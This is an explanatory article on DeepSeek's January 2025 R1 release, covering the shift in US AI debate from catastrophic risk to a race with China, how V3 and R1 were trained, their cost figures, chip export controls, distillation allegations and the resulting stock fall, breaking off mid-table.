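# DeepSeek's January 2025 release and the turn in AI debate from risk to the race with China

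## AI as a danger and AI as a race before January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that performed close to the best American systems and cost little to use. R1 was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download, run and modify its trained parameters. A week later US technology shares fell sharply, and politicians and investors spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Governments had spent much of 2023 discussing how AI might go catastrophically wrong. In the months after R1's release, they talked more about which country would lead in AI.

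American politicians had described AI as a contest with China since at least 2016. Warnings of catastrophe had their greatest influence in 2023 and were losing ground by the spring of 2024. On the day DeepSeek released R1, President Donald Trump repealed his predecessor's main order on AI safety, as his party had promised six months before. This history bears on the dispute over how far R1 caused the turn from risk to race. A second dispute is whether race talk, once it took hold, pushed safety concerns aside or took them over.

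### Frames, crowding out and absorption

Framing a subject means emphasizing some aspects of it over others. In Robert Entman's 1993 definition, which most communication scholars start from, that choice also suggests what the problem is, what causes it and what should be done about it. Researchers can code texts for frames, as *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) did for AI coverage in five major newspapers from 2009 to 2018.

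People who use the risk frame see AI chiefly as a technology that could cause grave harm and must be made safe. Their most serious concern is catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass casualties, irreversible loss of human control or extinction. They tend to ask for tests before release, legal duties on developers and agreements between states. People who use the race frame see AI chiefly as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. They usually want public money, fast construction and measures to slow China down, and many also want lighter rules at home.

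The danger and race frames share many premises. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements by their premises. Under what it calls the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything) can use it to speed up AI research. A small lead then grows until nobody can close it, and the leader can easily disarm every rival. Believers in the extinction doctrine accept nearly all of this, including how fast AI would advance, but they do not think the builders will be able to control the superintelligence. A person can therefore move from one doctrine to the other by changing their mind about control, and many experts hedge between the two. A milder kind of race talk, about jobs, technical standards and market share, does not require believing in superintelligence.

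Growing talk of a race with China can affect safety concerns in two ways. Crowding out means that the race frame draws attention and political support away from them. Absorption means that they are restated as reasons to beat or contain China. For example, a senator might want mandatory testing because a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Under crowding out, the senator stops raising the concern. Under absorption, the senator argues that America must stay ahead because Chinese models will help someone build the weapon.

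| Where to look | Under crowding out | Under absorption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeches and news | Mentions of catastrophic risk fall as mentions of China rise | Both turn up in the same text, with China as the source of danger |
| Laws and rules | Safety duties on American developers fail or lapse | Safety language moves into export controls, security rules and bans on Chinese products |
| Government safety bodies | They lose money, staff or remit | They carry on, with foreign models and national security as their business |
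| Safety advocates | They lose access to officials | They argue that safety requires an American lead |

The evidence will rarely be this clear. Risk talk can decline for reasons unrelated to China, such as boredom or disappointing products, and a simple word count would make that look like crowding out. Both outcomes can also occur at once, on different topics. Worries about weapons and hacking fit easily into a story about an adversary, but the worry that an American company might lose control of its own system does not, so it would probably drop out first.

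### The risk frame in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the press grew more alarmed soon afterwards. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared coverage before and after the release using FrameNet, a database that links words to the kinds of situation they describe. Language of warning took up a much larger share of the later coverage. Language about risky situations grew too, though only about 48% of those passages mentioned AI in connection with the risk. References to unspecified "AI risks" and "AI dangers" also became more common. The study is evidence that the press became more anxious, but weaker evidence of how many journalists had extinction in mind.

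In 2023, people who worried about catastrophic risks from AI were getting public attention. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on such risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were then building the leading frontier models (models at or near the highest level of general capability at their time).

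Governments acted within months. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told developers of the largest models to report their training runs to the government and share the results of safety tests, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. On 1 and 2 November the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could do catastrophic harm. The United States and China both signed, which *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) takes as a sign that both see a need for international cooperation on safety. In the same week Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test frontier models. The American institute was part of the Commerce Department's standards agency.

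The risk frame got little further than that. Later that November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who had sided with the board before changing sides, left the company in May 2024. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024), published on 16 May, treated his departure as the end of the argument and gave two reasons for the doomers' defeat, neither of which involved China. The first was that the public had got used to the limits and frustrations of existing AI tools, which made stories of doom look far-fetched. The second was that people who thought slowing AI would be a crime controlled much of the industry's money.

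Other commentators agreed on the direction of the debate but disagreed about the reason. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* reproduces the opening of a TechCrunch review of the year, which said the industry's practical and profitable vision of AI had drowned out the warnings. Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded the Zone* argued that the alarmists had overreached in 2023 and earned a backlash. Both are judgments rather than measurements, but their agreement is some evidence of the shift because one account is sympathetic to the people raising the alarm and the other is hostile to them.

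Government policy shifted more slowly than the debate. At a second summit, held in Seoul on 21 May 2024, less than a week after Axios had declared the fight over, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. In November 2024 the safety institutes of several countries met in San Francisco as a formal network.

### The race frame from 2016

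Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from 2026, dates American fears of losing to China to 2017, but Congress heard the argument a year earlier. On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the first congressional hearing devoted solely to AI. His opening remarks, which his office published as *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, contain almost all of the race argument. He said the United States led in AI but that this could soon change. "Ceding leadership in developing artificial intelligence to China, Russia and other foreign governments", he said, would leave the country at a technological disadvantage and might affect its security.

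One of the witnesses was Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, then a small nonprofit. His written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, pointed out that Chinese teams had won the top categories in that year's main image-recognition contest, and concluded that America must lead in developing and applying AI. It also asked companies and government to coordinate on safety, and recommended competing on products while cooperating on basic research. Nobody in 2016 seems to have thought that these requests conflicted.

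China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made it available in English on 1 August. According to China Daily's *Artificial intelligence plan* (2017), China was to reach the world's leading level by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025, and by 2030 be "one of the major artificial intelligence innovation centers globally". American versions tended to state the goal more strongly. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, gives the 2030 goal as being the global leader, which, unlike China Daily's wording, describes a race with a single winner. The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean either "major" or "main", so either reading is defensible.

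Companies were quick to use the idea of a race with China. Transformer recounts how Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told a 2018 Senate hearing prompted by a privacy scandal that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. According to New Yorker reporting that Transformer cites, Altman had told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

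*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, counted how often US news articles used four frames for AI. Of the 7.9 million articles searched from 2012 to 2020, 125,567 mentioned AI. Terms for the "competition" frame, such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "Sputnik", appeared within 20 characters of the mention 1,702 times, more than twice as often as those for any other frame. In 2020 the competition frame had 728 occurrences, or 1.3% of that year's AI articles. The closest frame to risk was "killer robots", whose search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". It had 96 occurrences that year.

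So before ChatGPT, the race frame was much more common than anything resembling the risk frame. But the count of competition articles includes rivalry between companies (Google is the organisation that appears most often in them), so it overstates talk of China specifically. More than 95% of AI articles used none of the four frames. As a share of AI coverage, the competition frame peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan, then dipped and levelled off. *Mainframes*, an earlier and smaller CSET study, sorted uses of the frame by purpose. Most uses explained the state of the world. Americans who used it to urge a policy change tended to come from the technology industry, the Senate or the Defense Department. The study's examples of the frame include the phrase "Sputnik Moment".

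### Early warnings about race talk

Some researchers were uneasy about this language from the start. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, provides the theory behind their unease. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus caution wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's caution. Every team therefore has a reason to be a little less cautious, and the more it hates the thought of a rival winning, the less cautious it will be. Disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, less obviously, when they know more about how capable their rivals are.

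If enmity raises the danger, talk that feeds enmity may raise it too, whether or not anyone is really racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh built on this kind of worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which they wrote in November 2017, four months after China's plan, and presented the following February. They considered the narrative of a race separately from an actual race, and argued that the risks included cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the effort to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. In April 2019, CNAS's *Killer Apps* similarly argued that the perception of a race might lead every country to rush to deploy unsafe systems.

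One defence of the race rhetoric is that the rivalry is real and would continue if people described it differently. According to a literature review by Yujia He and Richard Heeks, people usually justify talk of an "AI cold war" by pointing out that AI has both civilian and military uses, which makes it a matter of national security. Critics cited in the review answer that this narrative exaggerates China's capabilities, serves the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors, and produces the militarisation it warns about. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy by companies and states.

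### From rhetoric to export controls

Talk of an AI race with China became policy through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its final report in March 2021, the commission found the United States badly prepared for Chinese competition, according to Transformer's summary. It asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

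US export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, and the United States and its allies dominate the supply, so Washington can put pressure on China by restricting them. Under the rules of 7 October 2022, a firm needs a licence to sell China any chip above certain thresholds of computing power and communication speed, and the Commerce Department would usually refuse one. The rules also apply to foreign factories that rely on American technology, as nearly all advanced ones do. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, designed slower versions for China that stayed under the thresholds. Commerce restricted those versions too in October 2023, added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and on 13 January 2025 issued a rule extending licensing to most of the world.

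The 2022 controls came out eight weeks before ChatGPT and were shaped in part by people who worried about catastrophe. Transformer, drawing on a report in WIRED, traces the key work to a few officials with ties to CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the same shift in thinking around 2021 and 2022, from a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI to a concern that China might misuse it or reach AGI first. It looks very much as if concern about AI risk was being absorbed into the race with China more than two years before R1. However, the official justification for the controls was weapons and human rights abuses, and it did not mention AGI. Transformer also discloses that its main funder paid for much of the think-tank work it describes, and that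 Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind its article.

By 2023 talk of an AI race was so common that Chatham House (2023), the British foreign affairs institute, listed the idea of a race among states as one of four core assumptions of AI policy that needed questioning. Such talk came up even when Congress discussed the dangers of AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses over about 15 hours. At the first, on 16 May 2023, Altman said he feared the industry could do the world significant harm. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried at the same hearing that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and wanted AI that would strengthen open societies. Later a company founder warned the senators against copying Chinese-style regulation.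 Leach calls this strand "AI nationalism". Because the analysis relies on representative quotations, it shows that the strand was present but not how much of the hearings it took up.

### The argument in 2024

By 2024 two different race arguments were circulating. One held that AI is so dangerous that democracies must develop it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version in June 2024 in a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that a lead of only months could be decisive, and he wanted an enormous expansion of American computing power and electricity supply. Safety comes late in his plan. In the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, the United States first makes it clear that it will win, and only then offers China the peaceful benefits of the technology in exchange for non-proliferation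 and safety norms.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a milder version of this plan in October 2024. "Machines of Loving Grace" proposes that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that side with it. Both men took catastrophic risk seriously and had come to treat it as a reason to be ahead in AI.

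The other argument used China as a reason to leave American companies alone. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made it in an essay in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He used the language of people who warned about AI's dangers but dropped nearly all the rest of their argument, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance.

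His firm used the argument the next year against SB 1047, a California bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them if a model caused mass deaths or comparable damage. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which, Transformer reports, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". By the middle of that year, this was a common narrative among the industry's chief executives and lobbyists, according to a TIME article about a poll in which most voters preferred caution to speed.

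Still, China was only one of several arguments against the bill. The Andreessen Horowitz letter that Fortune (2024) quoted in July focused on harm to open-source developers, investment and small businesses. The legislature passed the bill in August, so arguments about AI's risks could still win votes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing mainly that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. Some who wanted to beat China did not oppose the bill. Anthropic, for example, said in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

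By late 2024, policy in Washington treated AI as both a danger and a race. Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October called for American leadership in AI and also gave the AI Safety Institute a central role in testing frontier models. On 16 November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress every year, made its first recommendation for 2024, a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. Altman had reportedly made the same comparison about China in 2017, and the commission was now advising Congress that the US should start such a programme itself. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote, in a passage Transformer quotes, that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior staff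 "came back to China".

Trump had won the presidential election on 5 November. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, and The New York Review of Books cited the platform's section on cryptocurrency and AI to explain why several technology magnates had switched their support to him. The platform's stated reasons for the repeal, which did not include China, were that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology.

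On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, Trump kept his promise to repeal Biden's executive order, which had instructed developers to report their largest training runs and test results. Three days later he called for an action plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) interprets the two steps together as deregulation meant to outpace China. On 21 January Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full page in The Washington Post to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". On 27 January, when the stock market reacted to R1, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, gave a reason for the repeal that the platform had not, writing that the Chinese model showed that the president "was right to rescind the Biden EO".

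## What DeepSeek built and what it cost

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng, an engineer born in 1985, co-founded in the mid-2010s to trade shares using machine learning. In 2021 the fund bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, before the United States restricted their sale to China, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 to work towards AGI, and funded it alone because outside investors could see no business model. By January 2025 DeepSeek had about 150 employees and hired only in China, often straight from the best universities.

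Specialists had been following DeepSeek for months. Its V2 model started a price war among Chinese AI firms in May 2024, and the company previewed a reasoning model that November. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose chat model, followed on 26 December. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the same underlying model to work through a problem at length before answering. People often confused the two in January 2025. The famous cost of under $6 million was for V3, while the scores close to OpenAI's best were R1's.

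### How V3 works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A dense model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, uses all of its parameters for every token. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, so it uses only a small part of the model for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, or about 5.5%, are active for any one token.

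Each of V3's 61 layers except three contains 256 small networks called experts, plus one shared expert that handles every token. For each token, the layer scores how well each of the 256 fits, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs. A few popular experts can end up with most of the work while the others learn little. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's score, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. The adjustment affects which experts receive the token but not how much their outputs count.

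*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, traces DeepSeek's design to a 2020 Google translation system and several models from 2024. It concludes that V3's architecture, at least, was not a sudden breakthrough.

Much of DeepSeek's other engineering work went into using its hardware efficiently. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for China. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which is a handicap when a model's experts are spread over many machines. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines, reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit. They also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in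 theory is twice as fast as using the usual 16-bit numbers.

V3 was also cheap to use. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that developers would pay $0.27 per million tokens of input and $1.10 per million of output, compared with $3 and $15 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had similar test scores. One reason for the low price is a technique from V2 that compresses the model's working memory of a conversation, by about 93% according to Patel and colleagues. They also suspected that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers.

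### How R1 learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the company posted in January and later revised for the journal Nature, describes the training in two stages. The first produced an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the version of V3 trained only to predict text. It gave the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions with known results and programming tasks with tests, but no worked solutions to imitate.

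The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, along with a reward for using the required format. The training method, a form of reinforcement learning, then compared each attempt with the others on the same question:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future and those with a negative one less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and format is ignored, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect, while a question that the model always gets right has none. Comparing the attempts with each other also saves memory,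 because the older standard method needs a second network to evaluate them, usually about as large as the model itself.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer. As the model increasingly went back over its work, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had not taught it to do this, though V3-Base's training data already included a great deal of mathematical reasoning from the web. The company's explanation is that the base model could already produce plausible solutions and that reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

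R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 selected samples and finished with a round that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1's reasoning is written in a chatty first person partly because DeepSeek chose that style for the product. The company cautioned that the style reflected its engineering and did not show that the model had acquired humanlike intelligence.

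| Test | Subject | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 53.3% | 61.7% |
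| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and competitive programming and clearly behind it in factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so small differences mean little. R1 also shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking of 24 January on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers. Patel and colleagues complained that DeepSeek had left out tests on which R1 did not lead, but DeepSeek's paper reports several such tests.

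Their other reservations are stronger. OpenAI had announced o1 in September 2024 and by January had shown much better results from its successor, o3. A month before R1, Google had released a reasoning model that was cheaper and scored higher on the three tests Google reported. R1 was a few months behind the best American work, but that was still much closer than most people in Washington had expected. R1 was also free for anyone to download, unlike o1 or Google's model.

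### The $5.576 million calculation

The cost figure comes from a short sum in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The unit is the GPU-hour, one chip running for one hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
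| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, not an amount anyone paid. The reported hours are plausible. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. To finish these in the pre-training hours, each chip would have had to run at about a third of its rated 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large training run.

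Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens. That is 11 times the GPU-hours DeepSeek used for V3, which generally scored better. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI quoted by Willison, said that models this capable were supposed to need clusters of about 16,000 chips. But Llama also has 11 times as many active parameters as V3, so V3's mixture-of-experts design can account for nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours. Meta could have adopted that design too.

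The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* said that the sum covered only the official training run, not earlier research or ablation experiments, in which developers remove one part of a system to see how much it matters. The sum also leaves out salaries and the cost of developing an early R1 model, whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. Headlines usually gave the figure without DeepSeek's caveat.

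The costs covered by the caveat can only be estimated. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter article by a researcher who trains open models at the nonprofit Ai2, estimates that V3's pre-training experiments used two to four times as much computing as the reported run. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would add $11 million to $22 million. The author's own team, for example, fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on the recipe for one release. The article estimates that running DeepSeek for a year cost closer to $500 million, counting chips, electricity and a team with 139 technical authors, and calls pricing a model by its final run "deceptive". The author later added a note that DeepSeek had been open about the limits of its figure.

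DeepSeek did not publish the cost of R1's own training until September 2025. heise online's *Deepseek-R1* notes that the January paper gave neither the cost nor the hardware. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek withheld the amount of computing because it would reveal how many chips the company had. The version in Nature gave the amount as 147,000 H800 GPU-hours on 512 chips, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. That is only about 5% of V3's total and does not support their suspicion, although, like V3's total, it covers only final training runs, and it leaves out trials on a smaller model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that the $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million spent on V3, the base model needed to build R1.

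Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the Nature paper, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*) that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve its algorithms. Outside researchers have no comparable way to check the company's total spending.

### The chips DeepSeek owned

The largest figures in the argument are for the machines in DeepSeek and High-Flyer's data centres, which the two companies used for share trading, research and answering users' questions as well as for training. Patel and colleagues believed the companies had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million.

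heise online's *DeepSeek* breaks down SemiAnalysis's count into 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a later and much slower chip for the Chinese market, and adds the 10,000 older A100s from 2021. It suggests that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI had misread this kind of estimate when he told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which would have been a far more powerful collection. All these counts are outsiders' estimates. Interconnects cites others that range from the equivalent of 20,000 A100s to 50,000.

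| Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| $294,000 | Renting chips for R1's final training, with V3-Base already built |
| $5.576 million | Renting chips for V3's final training run |
| About $500 million a year | Running the whole laboratory, as Interconnects estimates it |
| About $1.6 billion | Buying all the servers that DeepSeek and High-Flyer share, as Patel and colleagues estimate it |

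These numbers are consistent, because a company can own a billion dollars' worth of machines and use a small part of them for two months. People mistakenly compared V3's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were raising, which is a different kind of figure. A fairer comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Patel and colleagues say cost tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was several times cheaper to train, but it also came later, and they cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. That puts V3 roughly on trend, though they credit DeepSeek with being the first to reach that price.

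The political reaction depended partly on which cost figure people used. If a start-up had matched OpenAI for $6 million, neither money nor chips protected the American lead, and that interpretation drove the fall in Nvidia's shares on 27 January. DeepSeek was a less startling rival if it was a well-equipped laboratory that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and was a few months behind. V3's cost had been public for a month by then, so new information about the price cannot have caused the sudden alarm.

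### Had export controls failed?

Within days, people were citing R1 both as proof that the US chip controls were useless and as a reason to tighten them. In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Yasir Atalan wrote that R1 had come out "contrary to what export controls promised". He argued that the controls could not stop innovation, because people without the best chips would find other methods. V3 offers some support for this, since the controls had slowed the links between chips and DeepSeek put much of its engineering into working around slow links. But the controls explain only part of V3's efficiency. Google had used mixture-of-experts designs years before, and American laboratories, which faced no chip controls, had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time.

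Others replied that the controls had barely taken effect. The H800 was a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2022 rules, so DeepSeek could buy it legally for a year, and High-Flyer had bought its A100s before the controls existed. Patel and colleagues said this lag was the key to how DeepSeek had built such a large cluster. Amodei soon made a similar point when he argued for stricter controls. On this view, R1 showed that the 2022 rules were badly designed but did not test the later ones.

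The third claim was that DeepSeek had evaded the rules. The evidence is its estimated 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not lawfully sell to China after October 2022. According to heise online, DeepSeek obtained these chips on the grey market. If so, enforcement had failed on a large scale. But the H100s would not explain V3 or R1, since DeepSeek's papers describe training both on H800s. The H100s could have helped with serving users or with the experiments that the papers leave out of their costs.

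For these two models, the timing argument fits the known facts best. DeepSeek most likely bought the H800s while they were legal, and they were nearly as good as what American companies had. If that argument is right, the shortage would hurt more later, as models grew and more people used them. Even Atalan, whose CSIS commentary was sceptical of the controls, expected them to limit how widely Chinese companies could offer AI services, because answering millions of users takes many chips. DeepSeek's next major generation, V4, did not appear until April 2026, sixteen months after V3, and by that September the company was reportedly planning a data centre with 160,000 chips from its Chinese supplier, Huawei. A chip shortage would explain the gap, but so would ordinary research difficulties. The turn to Huawei also fits critics' warnings that an embargo would encourage China to build its own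 chip industry.

### The distillation allegations

DeepSeek was also accused of copying through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The technique is standard, and DeepSeek openly used it to train other companies' small models on R1's answers. But OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models. In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected came from DeepSeek, and Sacks said publicly that the evidence was substantial. In April, the House select committee on China judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used the technique unlawfully. None of them published data that would let outsiders check these claims.

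Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. The firmest public evidence is the company's own admission in its revised paper. *DeepSeek-R1* says that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The company denies including such material on purpose. This limited denial is believable, because by 2024 people had posted ChatGPT's answers all over the web. Interconnects points out that, for the same reason, traces of ChatGPT in V3 prove little about how they got there. The article adds that such text is hard to filter out, and that a developer might prefer not to look too closely if the text improves the model.

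Deliberate copying would mean sending OpenAI's models large numbers of chosen questions and training on the replies. OpenAI could detect this in its account records, which are not public. Even if DeepSeek copied this way, it would not easily explain R1's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of reasoning from users, so there was little to copy directly, and R1-Zero learned from whether its answers to problems with known solutions were correct. When the Nature paper appeared, DeepSeek denied that its success had depended on rivals' outputs, Scientific American reported. Distillation could still have improved V3-Base before the reinforcement learning began, or R1's ordinary conversation afterwards.

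## The stock market fall and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, the day of Trump's inauguration, but share prices hardly reacted until the following Monday, the 27th. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts mentioning DeepSeek by 17 groups of users on Bluesky, a social network. In the first week, these posts rose slightly among AI researchers, computer scientists, engineers and people who often discuss AI, but stayed largely flat among groups further from the subject. On the 27th, economists who followed nobody already posting about DeepSeek began posting about it at about 340 times the normal rate. The figure for AI researchers, who had been discussing the company for longer, was 19 times. Bluesky is a poor guide to what investors or senators were thinking, but the delay there matches the one in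 share prices.

### The week before the fall

The biggest AI news that week was Trump's announcement on 21 January of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion of private money on data centres. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary by Huw Roberts for the British defence institute RUSI, calls Stargate perhaps the starkest example of the industry's belief that bigger is better. Stargate's budget made DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 for $5.6 million even more startling.

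DeepSeek's free phone app, released on 10 January, let anyone with a phone try the model for themselves. By the 24th it had passed a million downloads, according to an estimate in Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025). On Sunday 26 January it reached first place among free apps in Apple's US store, up from 31st a couple of days earlier. By Monday morning the total was 2.6 million downloads, Economy Middle East reported, and more than 80% of them had come in the previous seven days.

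### Why Nvidia's shares fell

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost $589 billion in market value (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*). At the time, this was the largest one-day loss for any company, exceeding Nvidia's own record of $279 billion from the previous September. US technology shares lost about $1 trillion in total.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by a Bank of Italy economist, compares closing prices on Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January.

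| Share or index | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
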